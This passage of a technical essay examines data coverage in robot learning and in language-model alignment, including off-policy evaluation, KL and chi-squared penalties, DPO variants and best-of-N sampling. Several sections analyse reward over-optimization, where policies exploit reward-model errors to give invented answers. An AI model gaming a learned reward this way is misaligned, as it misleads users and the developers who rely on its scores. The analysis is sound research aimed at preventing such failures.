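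This result is mostly consistent with the nine-point experiment. In that experiment, the robot had to pick up objects wherever they were, and spreading out the 90 demonstrations more than doubled its success. In ComManip, the robot first moves the object into the small area its data cover. The usual way to lower the concentrability coefficient is to widen the data distribution until it covers what the policy will encounter, but ComManip lowers it by changing what the policy encounters. If the small area is a tenth of the table and every target is moved there, concentrated data are ten times as dense as spread-out data in the area where the policy works.

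Concentrating the data too much can lower success. On a mug-hanging task, success peaked at the third of five area sizes. The benefit was also smallest for π0.5, which did best of the five models without repositioning. It gained 19 percentage points, while the others gained at least 42. Driving along a table addresses only the target's location, so it can't turn a dropped or jammed object into a familiar one.

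Lai and colleagues limit the number of base movements. When the robot reaches the limit, it runs its policy even if the target is still outside the familiar range. This is reasonable if the goal is task success, because the attempt might work. A developer concerned with safety would rather have the robot stop or ask for help, particularly since it has just detected that it is outside its data.

Broad coverage also helps less where the robot must be precise. *DUO Policy* (Jia, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies videos of human hands, which are cheap to collect and cover a workspace densely. Translating hand movements into gripper movements introduces a systematic error η. Each state s has a tolerance ε(s), the largest error with which the task can still succeed. The videos are useful where |η| < ε(s), as when the arm moves through open space. But if the translation is off by 1 cm and a coffee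 capsule fits its holder with 2 mm to spare, the policy will learn to miss by 1 cm, however many videos it is trained on.

Jia and colleagues therefore train one policy on the broad data and another on a few precise robot recordings, and use human interventions to learn when to switch between them. In a simulated coffee task with 40 recordings from the target robot, this method succeeded in 71% of trials, compared with 56% for the best alternative. On a simple stacking task, an ordinary single policy did better, with 98% success compared with 94%. These simulations used deliberately noisy demonstrations by another robot arm in place of human video.

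The finding concerns accuracy more than coverage. Near the holder, the videos may satisfy positivity for states, but the recorded actions are wrong, and more such data would not remove a constant error. The tolerance is also a guide to how large a region should be when checking positivity. A 30 cm cube contains 27,000 regions at 1 cm resolution and 27 million at 1 mm, so precise contact makes positivity much harder to satisfy in table coordinates. The second policy avoids much of this difficulty by using only cameras on the robot's wrist and moving relative to the gripper, so a capsule looks the same wherever the machine stands.

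### Success rates and harm

A success rate counts stopping with the jar still on the table and smashing the jar as the same failure, so two policies with 70% success can fail in completely different ways. Better coverage probably reduces some kinds of harm, since a robot that can regrasp a slipping box drops fewer boxes, but it could increase others. Retrying helps in a packing task with a six-minute limit, but if each attempt has a 1% chance of breaking the object, the chance of breaking it over 20 attempts is 18%.

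A few of the results come closer to safety. Kshitiz and colleagues let their policies practise until each had succeeded 50 times on each of five long simulated tasks. The policy trained on standard demonstrations needed an average of 3,810 attempts per task, while the one trained with disturbances needed 160. On a real robot, reaching 20 successes took 82 attempts with standard training and 28 with disturbances. Fewer failed attempts mean fewer chances to damage something, though most of these failures may have been harmless. After practice, the real robot with standard training still knocked over or dropped a bottle of soap in 12 of 20 trials, and a safety evaluation should count events like these.

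Practice can itself be dangerous. At one critical moment in a simulated task, Kowshik and colleagues found that the action that worked was far outside the range their starting policy would produce, so the robot had to depart from that policy to discover it. On real hardware, they kept each joint within 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, of the starting policy's proposal. Such a limit makes accidents less likely, but it may also rule out the correction that a task needs. Kowshik and colleagues name safety as one reason why robots can't yet practise without an operator.

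Chawla and Shome ran the most direct test, placing a pillar in the middle of the workspace. A filter removed demonstrations that would hit the pillar before RE4 searched for one to replay. RE4 with the filter held up much better than RE4 without it or the diffusion policy. Like the shields discussed earlier, the filter works only if the location of the danger is known. It also needs demonstrations that go around the pillar. If every operator took the direct route, the filter leaves nothing to replay.

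None of this settles whether missing data cause harm. Testing that would take an experiment that varies coverage and counts harm separately from failure. A developer could take the disturbed packing data, remove every recovery from one kind of trouble, such as a jar lying on its side, and replace them with an equal amount of other recordings. The developer would then start policies trained on the full and reduced data from that state and record drops, collisions and excessive force as well as success. If harm rises only in that state, the reduced coverage is the cause. Repeating this with different numbers of recoveries, from none to many, would show how much data is enough. Safe stops should be counted separately, because a policy that stops when it lacks data would rarely succeed but would also cause little harm.

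The number of trials matters as much as the design. If a robot causes no harm in 20 trials, its true rate of harm could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A thousand trials without harm lower that limit to 0.3%, and showing that a robot harms something less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 trials without harm. Current real-robot tests are therefore large enough to detect only frequent accidents. Simulation can provide enough trials, and it is the only reasonable place to test falls down the stairs, but its results apply to a real robot only as far as the simulator models forces, friction and breakage accurately.

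## Whether coverage can be checked from the data

The calculation behind the previous section's limits on a robot's rate of harm also applies to gaps in a dataset. If an event has probability p, the chance that n independent samples don't include it is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So if 10,000 independent samples never show the robot's operators driving forward from cell 3, we can be 95% confident that this pair's data probability is below 0.03%.

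Positivity requires a probability above zero, so checking it takes a lower bound rather than an upper one. If a pair has never appeared in the data, its probability could still be zero, however large the sample. A single appearance rules out zero but gives only a small lower bound, about 5 in a million at 95% confidence for one case in 10,000 samples.

Independence matters too. Ten thousand frames from 20 recordings are closer to 20 samples than to 10,000 if each operator has fixed habits.

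### The probability of something new

The 3/n rule also requires choosing the event before looking at the data. For example, a dataset of 10,000 chatbot responses, no two alike, contains no case of the event "a response that isn't in this dataset", but the next response will almost certainly be one.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate for this situation while breaking codes in the Second World War:

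probability that the next sample is new ≈ (number of items seen exactly once) / n

The estimate works because a sample's item is absent from all the other samples exactly when it occurs once in the whole dataset. The share of samples whose item occurs only once therefore estimates the chance that one more sample would contain a new item.

If 200 state-action pairs occur exactly once among 10,000 robot samples, the estimate is that about 2% of future samples will contain a new pair. For the 10,000 different responses, the estimate is 100%, which is correct but useless. A developer would have to group the responses into kinds first, and the result would depend on the grouping. The estimate also doesn't show whether the 2% is spread over a few unseen pairs or a million, or whether any of them is dangerous.

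### Refuting strict positivity

Medical researchers often check overlap by plotting estimated treatment probabilities. In *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, Lei, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) warn that such a plot is meaningful only if the model behind the estimates is right.

Lei and colleagues define the overlap slack as the smallest probability of either treatment for any kind of patient. Multiplying the slack by the number of patients gives the effective number of observations when researchers assume nothing about the outcomes. For example, 10,000 patients with a slack of 0.001 give 10 effective observations.

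Without further assumptions, no sample can show that the slack is above a given floor, because a kind of patient who always gets the same treatment could be too rare to appear in the sample. But a sample can show that the slack is *below* a floor, because strict overlap limits how accurately treatment can be predicted, as D'Amour and colleagues showed. If a rule for predicting a chatbot's refusals is wrong on only 20 of 10,000 new prompts, strict overlap with η = 0.01 is not credible, because it implies at least 100 errors on average.

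### Policies that seek out the gaps

The 3/n rule and the Good-Turing estimate describe further samples from the data distribution, but training may push a policy towards items missing from the data.

Suppose a reward model overrates invented life stories, and none appear in 10,000 sampled answers. The 3/n rule puts the probability of such a story below 0.03%, but a policy that maximizes the learned reward will produce one every time. Its concentrability coefficient is then at least 3,300. If the probability is exactly 0.03%, a best-of-N search over 10,000 samples would also find one 95% of the time.

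The rule works again if the samples come from the trained policy. If 10,000 fresh responses contain nothing harmful, that policy's rate of harm on the same kind of prompts is probably below 0.03%. But someone has to run the policy and recognize any harm, and further training makes the result out of date.

### Importance weights and effective sample size

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from data that another policy produced. Importance sampling, the method described earlier for whole trajectories, gives each recorded response an importance weight,

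w = π(y | x) / D(y | x)

and averages the rewards with these weights. The effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

It equals the number of samples if all weights are the same, and is close to 1 if a single sample dominates.

In the earlier example about the South African president, a policy that gives each answer a third of the time has weights of 0.48 for correct answers, 1.15 for outdated ones and 33.3 for invented ones, which make up only 1% of the data distribution. Here are two datasets of 100 answers that this distribution could easily produce:

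| Correct | Outdated | Invented | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 29 | 1 | 8.6 |
| 71 | 29 | 0 | 83 |

The second dataset has no information about an answer that the new policy gives a third of the time, yet its effective sample size is almost ten times higher than the first dataset's. There is a 37% chance of drawing a dataset with no invented answer. One sign of the problem is that the average weight is only 0.67, when it should be about 1. But many methods rescale the weights to average 1, which hides this sign.

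*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes the same problem with sampling until the estimated variance is small relative to the squared mean. That ratio can be low for a while because the sample hasn't yet reached the region that causes most of the variance, so sampling stops too early.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, also call the estimated variance inherently unreliable as a test of convergence. They prove that if the log-ratio between the new policy and the data distribution stays close to its average, the required sample size is roughly exp(KL), where KL is the divergence of the new policy from the data distribution. A divergence of 0.1 per token adds up to 20 over 200 tokens, which requires about 500 million samples. For rescaled weights, they construct a quantity whose true value can be close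 to 0 but whose estimate is exactly 1 at least 95% of the time when the sample is 400 times too small. Repeating the calculation on new samples would give the same wrong answer almost every time.

### High effective sample size with poor coverage

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) encountered this problem with real chatbots. The study collected responses from five policies to each of 4,961 English prompts from Chatbot Arena. Llama 3.3 70B supplied the logged data, and the other four were the policies to evaluate. GPT-5's scores served as the ground truth, and GPT-4.1 nano, a much cheaper model, was the judge for routine scoring.

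The raw importance weights were nearly useless, so Landesberg and Narayan replaced them with smoother weights that depend only on the cheap judge's score. They also measured coverage directly by counting the logged responses that were typical of a policy. They called a response typical if its average log-probability per token was within the range of that policy's most typical 90% of responses.

| Policy to evaluate | Raw ESS | ESS after smoothing | Logged responses typical of the policy | Error factor |
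|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new random seed | 26% | 99% | 80% | 1.9 |
| Same model, new system prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.7% | 82% | 19% | 23.8 |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% | 26% | 37.6 |

After smoothing, the weighted estimates rank two policies correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance, even though the effective sample size looks excellent. Smoothing gives two responses with the same score the same weight, even if the new policy would write one often and the other never. This makes the weights more even without adding any data on the responses the new policy prefers.

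The error factor comes from a lower bound on the standard error of any estimate of this kind:

standard error ≥ (σ / √n) · (α / √β) · √(1 + χ²)

Here σ is the smallest noise in the true scores within the typical region, α is the share of the new policy's responses in that region (0.9 by construction), and β is the share of logged responses there. The χ² term measures how differently the two policies spread their responses within the region.

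Landesberg and Narayan emphasize β and advise against relying on logs when it is below 70%. But in their own results, low β seems to contribute less to the error than the mismatch within the region. For Llama 3.1 405B, α/√β is only about 2.1, so the mismatch must account for most of the factor of 24. Of the three policies that differ from the logged one, the one with the new system prompt has the highest β but also the worst error factor.

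The recorded log-probabilities were also unreliable, which contributed to the failure. The copy with a new seed shows this, because its raw effective sample size was 26% when it should have been about 100%. Landesberg and Narayan say they can't cleanly separate the effect of the unreliable log-probabilities from that of poor coverage.

Generating fresh responses from each policy worked much better. With the cheap judge calibrated against a small set of GPT-5 scores, this method ordered 94% of pairs correctly. It doesn't need the logs to cover the new policy's responses, but the calibration must hold for those responses. Landesberg and Narayan recommend testing this with 50 to 200 expensive labels per policy. The test detected the problem with the unhelpful policy, which the calibrated judge overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the test checks only the average, so it can miss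 rare failures. Even if none of 200 labeled answers is disastrous, the rate of disastrous answers could still be as high as 1.5% by the 3/n rule.

### Best-of-N as a test case

Best-of-N sampling makes the loss of coverage easy to calculate. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the fact that the importance weight depends only on a response's rank. If a share F of the model's responses to a prompt score lower, and there are no ties, the weight is

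w = N · F^(N−1)

With N = 256, the weight is almost zero for a median response, about 20 for one at the 99th percentile, and 256 for the best. The effective sample size for weights of this form is about 2n/N, or 31 for n = 3,973 prompts.

Schweisthal and colleagues measured an effective sample size of about 25 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using three language models and two reward models. Each prompt had 512 stored responses, but the evaluation had a correctness label for only one of them. With N = 1, all prompts count equally, so the effective sample size is the full 3,973. Doubling N from 256 to 512 left an effective sample size of roughly 10, and 99.5% of the prompts had zero weight at N = 512.

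At N = 256, the 95% confidence intervals for purely weighted estimates contained the true accuracy 92% to 95% of the time, but they were 63 to 74 percentage points wide. Schweisthal and colleagues' preferred estimator also uses predicted rewards and corrects them with the weighted prediction errors. Its intervals were much narrower but contained the true accuracy only 75% to 90% of the time.

Such errors do more damage when a developer picks whichever policy has the highest estimate. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a worse policy with little data gets a higher estimate than a better, well-covered one 36.5% of the time, purely because of noise. The paper's remedy drops the correction wherever the weight is too large. This reduces the noise but leaves the estimate dependent on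 the reward model where data are scarce.

Schweisthal and colleagues instead use a larger N only if a lower confidence bound shows an improvement over N = 1. They tested this rule on a case where every larger N lowered accuracy. With their preferred estimator, picking the N with the highest estimate led to a harmful choice in 73% of runs, and the cautious rule reduced this to 14%. That is still well above the intended 5%, because the confidence intervals were too narrow. With the purely weighted estimates, the rule chose a harmful N in only 1% of runs, but it gave up part of the benefit when the reward model was good. It lost from about a third of the available gain for one language model to almost nine tenths for another, which gained 0.4 of a possible 3.1 percentage points.

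### Comparing meanings instead of probabilities

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, avoid probability ratios altogether. They convert each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then weight the human-labelled responses so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new policy's responses. The technique for finding these weights, optimal transport, minimizes the total distance over which weight has to move. The final estimate is

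average automatic score of the new policy's responses + weighted average of (human score − automatic score) on the labelled responses

Tests on Chatbot Arena votes estimated how often people prefer a model's answers. For GPT-4, the method's average error was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the best alternative. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 1.0, compared with 6.5. When simple word counts replaced embeddings, a method based on ratios did better than this one in one of four comparisons and tied with it in another.

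The method still assumes positivity, but for regions of meaning rather than exact texts. Every response the new policy might give must be close in meaning to responses that could have been labelled. The automatic scorer's error must also change gradually with meaning, which is doubtful for two medical answers that differ only in the dose.

The invented life story shows what happens when the assumption fails. The automatic scorer gives it a 2 but scores correct and outdated answers exactly right. If the labelled data contain only correct and outdated answers, every correction is zero, whatever the weights. The estimate for a policy that always invents a story is then 2, but the true value is −1.

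For agents that act over many steps, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) instead trains a model of the environment on logged runs and simulates the new policy in it. This also avoids ratios, but the simulation has to extrapolate when the new policy reaches a situation that isn't in the logs.

### Choosing between checkpoints

The coverage profile, the share of good responses to which a model gives far too little probability, would be more useful to know than cross-entropy. Chen and colleagues, who proposed it in *The Coverage Principle*, point out that it can't be estimated in general. Suppose a model gives a recorded response a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. That is excellent if the response's true probability is 10⁻³⁹ and terrible if it is 10⁻³⁰, and seeing the response once doesn't reveal which is true. The coverage profile can be estimated if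 the model was trained to imitate another model whose probabilities are available. Cross-entropy avoids the problem because it uses only the model's own probabilities.

For choosing between saved versions of a model, or checkpoints, Chen and colleagues propose a tournament on held-out data. For each pair of checkpoints, the developer counts the responses to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. The winner is the checkpoint whose worst result is lowest. With N = 100, the results might look like this:

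| Checkpoint | Against A | Against B | Against C | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| B | 2% | – | 2% | 2% |
| C | 6% | 3% | – | 6% |

The developer would choose B. Chen and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the winner's coverage profile at 1,000 is at most the best checkpoint's profile at 10, plus 0.1 and a small term that depends on the number of samples. Setting N to 10,000 reduces the 0.1 to 0.01, but the guarantee then compares the winner's profile at a million with the best checkpoint's profile at 100. Another version of the tournament removes the added 0.1 or 0.01, but it requires samples from every checkpoint, and one checkpoint must be within a fixed factor of the true probability for every response.

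In Chen and colleagues' graph task, the tournament picked checkpoints that solved more problems within N attempts than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence did. But a tournament only ranks the checkpoints against each other. If they all assign almost no probability to correct answers in Zulu, none has a large lead on those answers, and the winner can have a perfect result without covering them.

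## Whether staying close to a reference model can replace coverage

Developers who can't tell whether their data cover what a policy will do can still try to keep the policy near the responses that raters saw. The usual tool is the KL penalty for leaving the reference policy π₀. With a penalty of strength β, training maximizes

Ĵ(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where Ĵ(π) is the policy's average score under the reward model. Liu and colleagues note that the penalty stabilizes training when the reward model is noisy or wrong. If the rated responses came from π₀, the reward model should be most reliable on responses that π₀ often gives.

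As before, the best policy for this objective is proportional to π₀ · exp(r̂/β). In the example about the South African president, suppose the reference policy gives correct, outdated and invented answers with probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The reward model scores them 1, 0 and 2, although an invented answer has a true reward of −1.

| Penalty β | KL divergence | Invented answers | Score from the reward model | True reward |
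|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 1% | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 3% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 9% | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 44% | 1.43 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 4.57 | 99.7% | 2.00 | −0.99 |

As the penalty weakens, the score rises, but the true reward improves and then collapses. Researchers call this reward over-optimization. A strong penalty avoids the collapse here, but a developer who sees only the score column can't tell which row to choose.

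### Coverage within a KL ball

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) examines how much coverage the penalty can replace. It compares DPO with online training, in which a fixed reward model scores the policy's new responses. Both methods learn from the same comparisons between responses sampled from π₀.

DPO needs no separate reward model because the formula for the best policy can be solved for the reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, the reward equals β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)), so any policy implies a reward function. DPO picks the policy whose implied rewards best fit the raters' choices.

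Song and colleagues use two coverage conditions. Global coverage requires π(y)/π₀(y) ≤ C for every policy and response. Since some policy always gives the response that π₀ gives least often, this amounts to strict positivity with a floor of 1/C. The local condition requires the same inequality only for policies in a KL ball, meaning those within some KL divergence of π₀. Under either condition, the regret is at most of the order of

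C · ε

where ε is the root-mean-square error of the learned rewards on responses from π₀, and regret here includes the KL penalty. For DPO, C is the global constant. For online training, it is the constant for a ball of radius 2R/β, if the learned rewards lie between −R and R.

That radius holds because the reference policy has zero penalty and the trained policy does at least as well on the penalized objective. The trained policy can score at most 2R higher than the reference policy, so β times the KL divergence between them can't exceed 2R.

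Song and colleagues use an example with three responses, the third of which π₀ never gives, to show that DPO needs the global condition. Suppose β is 0.1 and the best penalized policy gives the first two responses with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If another policy's implied rewards for both are too low by 0.01, its probabilities for them are multiplied by e^(−0.1), which makes them 0.543 and 0.362, and the remaining 0.095 goes to the third response. This policy's implied rewards are almost perfect on the data, but its KL divergence from π₀ is infinite because π₀ never gives the third response.

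The example shows that accuracy on the data doesn't rule out such a policy, but not that DPO would select it. The infinite loss comes entirely from the KL term, since the third response might be good. A language model's softmax also never gives a response probability zero. If π₀ gave the third response a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the KL divergence would be about 4 and the penalty about 0.4.

Online training does better in this example mostly because its rewards are bounded. Giving the third response a probability of 9.5% implies a reward of about 4.4. If learned rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the best penalized policy can raise the third response's probability by a factor of at most e²⁰, to about 5 × 10⁻¹². Song and colleagues acknowledge that online training would also fail if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. They consider bounds realistic because developers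 commonly clip or normalize rewards, whereas DPO's implied rewards have no natural limit.

Their remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it from the current policy's own responses, which need no labels. They tested it in 2024 on summaries written by two small Pythia models, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL divergence, DPO | KL divergence, HyPO |
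|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

On general chat, HyPO raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 26.0% to 30.7%, while DPO raised it to 28.4%. On summarization, HyPO did worse than published results for PPO, which uses a separate reward model.

Even the smallest KL divergence in the table, 27, allows a policy to always give a response that the reference policy gives about twice in a trillion samples.

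### How a small divergence can hide a large ratio

The KL divergence averages the *logarithm* of the ratio π/π₀, while the bounds on regret depend on the ratio itself. Suppose a policy moves 1% of its probability to a response that π₀ gives once in a million samples, and leaves the proportions of the other responses unchanged. The ratio for that response is 0.01/10⁻⁶ = 10,000, but the KL divergence is only

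0.01 · log(10,000) + 0.99 · log(0.99) ≈ 0.08 nats

(a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio without taking its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · π(y)/π₀(y) − 1

In this case it is about 100. The table repeats the calculation for other reference probabilities.

| Reference probability | Ratio | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
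|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10¹⁰ | 0.22 | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁹⁸ | 2.2 | 10⁹⁶ |

Long responses commonly have probabilities around 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If 1% of answers are dangerous, the average reward may hardly change, and the KL divergence may not reveal the problem either.

Song and colleagues point out this weakness themselves. If the new policy gives a response probability p, a KL divergence of ε allows that probability to be roughly exp(ε/p) times the response's probability under π₀. With p = 1% and a divergence of 1, that factor is about 10⁴³. A limit on the KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee local coverage with a small constant, which requires an extra assumption about π₀. They conjecture that KL-penalized training has no useful guarantee when the data cover only one good policy.

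### A penalty on the ratio itself

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence. Its definition of the divergence includes a factor of one half, which would make the 100 above a 50. The formulas here use the ordinary definition and put the factor of one half in the penalty.

Let A(π) = 1 + χ²(π ‖ π₀), the average ratio under π. It never exceeds the concentrability coefficient, which is the largest ratio. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error under any policy satisfies

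average error under π ≤ ε · √A(π)

where ε is again the root-mean-square error under π₀. In the example about the president, ε is √(0.01 · 3²) = 0.3. A policy that always invents an answer has A = 100, so the inequality gives 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is the actual error.

A chi-squared penalty makes the score pessimistic, in the sense used earlier for offline learning. For any β > 0,

ε · √A(π) ≤ βA(π)/2 + ε²/(2β)

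so subtracting the right-hand side from Ĵ(π) gives a lower bound on the policy's true value. The last term is the same for every policy, so maximizing Ĵ(π) − βA(π)/2 also maximizes this lower bound. The earlier argument for pessimism then gives, for any good policy π\*,

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε√A(π\*) + βA(π\*)/2 + ε²/(2β)

With the best β, the right-hand side is 2ε√A(π\*). If the error ε is 0.05 and the average ratio A(π\*) is 2, the regret is at most 0.14. As with other pessimistic methods, only the good policy's ratio appears in the bound.

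For responses that keep positive probability, the ratio grows linearly with the score under the chi-squared penalty and exponentially under the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, the chi-squared policy invents an answer about the president 11% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the KL policy. The same β isn't equally strict for both penalties, so a fairer comparison uses the best β for each. The KL policy then reaches a true reward of 0.81 and the chi-squared policy 0.94. At β = 0.01, the chi-squared policy also invents an answer every time.

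Huang, Zhan and colleagues build this idea into DPO by changing one line. In their method, χPO, the implied reward is

β · [π(y)/π₀(y) + log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

If true rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05, the best policy under this penalty can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of about 21, up to constants. Under a KL penalty, the factor can reach about e²⁰, or 500 million. The number of comparisons χPO needs provably grows in proportion to A(π\*), so χPO has a single-policy guarantee.

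The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the implied rewards are bounded, and that the class of policies contains the best penalized one. The sample size also contains a factor of e^(4R), where R is the range of true rewards. This factor is about 55 when R is 1 and about 500 million when R is 5. It grows so quickly because raters almost always reject a much worse response, so their choices give little information about the size of the gap. The best β depends on A(π\*), which nobody knows. If β is chosen without it, the regret bound grows with A(π\*) instead of with its square root.

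The Bradley-Terry assumption can't simply be dropped. If preferences can be cyclic, the goal becomes finding a policy that no other policy beats, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that covering one such policy isn't enough. They construct two problems in which the data cover such a policy with a coefficient of at most 2, but every method has an error of at least 1/8 in one of them, no matter how many comparisons it has.

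### Can a stronger KL penalty do the same?

An example from Huang, Zhan and colleagues shows how a KL penalty can fail. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons. A safe response has probability 1/2 under the reference model and a reward of 1/2. Two rare responses each have probability 1/2,000, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. All other responses have a reward of 0. Quite often neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model may then score the rare response with zero reward highest.

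With β = 0.072, the KL-penalized policy gives this worthless response half the time and has a regret of 0.25 relative to the safe response. With a chi-squared penalty and β = 0.032, the policy gives it less than 1% of the time and has a regret of about 0.005. But doubling the KL penalty's β to 0.145 also lowers the regret, to 0.03, so this example doesn't show that the KL penalty fails for every β. To show that, Huang, Zhan and colleagues use a more elaborate construction, in which every β either fails to control the reward model's errors or holds the policy too close to the reference.

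Their experiments are in line with this. They trained a Pythia model with a billion parameters to write summaries, and GPT-4o compared the results with a baseline:

| β | Passes over the data | Win rate, χPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

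χPO was far more robust to weak penalties and long training, though it also got worse after four passes at β = 0.05. At each method's best setting, the difference was within the noise. The chi-squared penalty therefore helps most when a developer can't tune β and the length of training against reliable judgments.

### Faster learning for a penalized goal

A KL penalty can reduce the amount of data needed if the penalized objective is itself the goal. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, proved this in October 2026 for Q-learning from a fixed dataset. Their first algorithm replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update with a smooth version:

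V(s) = β · log Σ π₀(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β)

To come within Δ of the best penalized value, it needs a number of transitions of the order of

e^(H(H+1)/β) · H⁸ · S · A · C / (βΔ)

for H steps, S states and A actions, where C is the concentrability coefficient of the best penalized policy. Offline methods without the penalty typically need a number proportional to 1/Δ². The improvement comes from the shape of the penalized objective. Near its maximum, the loss is proportional to the *square* of the error in Q, and that squared error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of samples.

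The exponential factor makes this bound useless in many cases. With 10 steps and β = 1, it is about 10⁴⁸. Raising β to 100 reduces it to 3, but total rewards then can't exceed 10, so the penalty lets the policy favour one action over another by at most a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.1, relative to π₀. A policy restricted this much has hardly learned anything. Hao and colleagues remove the exponential factor by adding a pessimistic penalty for rarely seen state-action pairs, which leaves

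H⁷ · S · A · C / (βΔ)

So even with a KL penalty, they need pessimism to get a bound that is practical for more than a few steps.

The theorems assume finite sets of states and actions and independent trajectories, which limits what they imply about coverage. The best penalized policy gives positive probability to every action that π₀ might take, however bad, so the data must include all those actions in the states the penalized policy visits. If π₀ produced the data, this holds automatically, although C can still be large.

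The faster rate also disappears if the developer wants the true reward to be nearly as high as possible. The penalty on a good policy is β times its KL divergence from π₀, so β has to shrink in proportion to Δ to keep the penalty within Δ. The second bound then grows in proportion to 1/Δ² again.

### When best-of-N finds the errors

Best-of-N sampling stays close to the reference policy in a stronger sense than KL-penalized training. It can't make any response more than N times as likely as under π₀, so its concentrability coefficient is at most N and its KL divergence at most log N. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that it can still over-optimize a reward model. For rewards between 0 and 1, its regret relative to a good policy π\* is at most

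A(π\*)/N + ε√N

apart from constants and logarithms. More samples make it likelier that a good response is among them, which shrinks the first term. They also turn up more responses that the reward model overrates.

A better proof can't remove the second term, because for any N there are problems where the regret is of the order of ε√N. Suppose the reward model is right except on a group of responses with a total reference probability of 1/N, which it overrates by ε√N. Its root-mean-square error is then ε, and N samples include at least one of these responses about 63% of the time. With ε = 0.05 and N = 100, the reward model overrates them by 0.5. If their true reward is lower than that of the alternatives by slightly less than 0.5, they still score highest, and best-of-100 loses about 0.3 on average.

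Choosing the best N has limited benefit. With ε = 0.05 and A(π\*) = 2, the two terms are equal at about 12 samples, where each is 0.17. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in general, no choice of N improves on this dependence on ε, although N can be tuned successfully if the good policy's *largest* ratio is also small.

Their remedy applies the chi-squared penalty while sampling:

- Draw N responses and find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) equals 1.
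- Go through the responses, accept each with a probability proportional to max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β), and return the first accepted one.

For the question about the president with β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.87. The method accepts every invented answer, 11% of the correct ones and none of the outdated ones. Correct answers are 70 times as common as invented ones among the samples, so invented ones make up only 11% of what the method returns. With a million samples, that share stays about the same, whereas best-of-N would almost certainly return an invented answer. With a well-chosen β, the regret is on the order of ε√A(π\*), which is 0.07 in the numerical example above. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

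Huang, Block and colleagues ran experiments with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with sampling one response, when best-of-N uses 8,192 samples. The MMLU results cover only its mathematics and chemistry questions.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
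| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 |
| Gemma (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Llama (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +25.4 | +24.5 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +16.2 | +21.1 |

On a third task, harder mathematics problems, best-of-N improved accuracy with all four reward models. Even with 8,192 samples, it was more accurate than a single sample in ten of the twelve combinations of task and reward model. The pessimistic method had a higher average than best-of-N in eight combinations, but many of the differences are within the statistical error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the experimenters chose its best β while keeping N fixed for best-of-N.

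They suggest that best-of-N may work well when answers are marked only right or wrong. The best policy then spreads its probability over the correct answers in proportion to π₀, so the average and largest ratios of its probabilities to π₀'s are equal. Under their theory, a well-chosen N should be nearly optimal in this case.

### Errors that training ignores or benefits from

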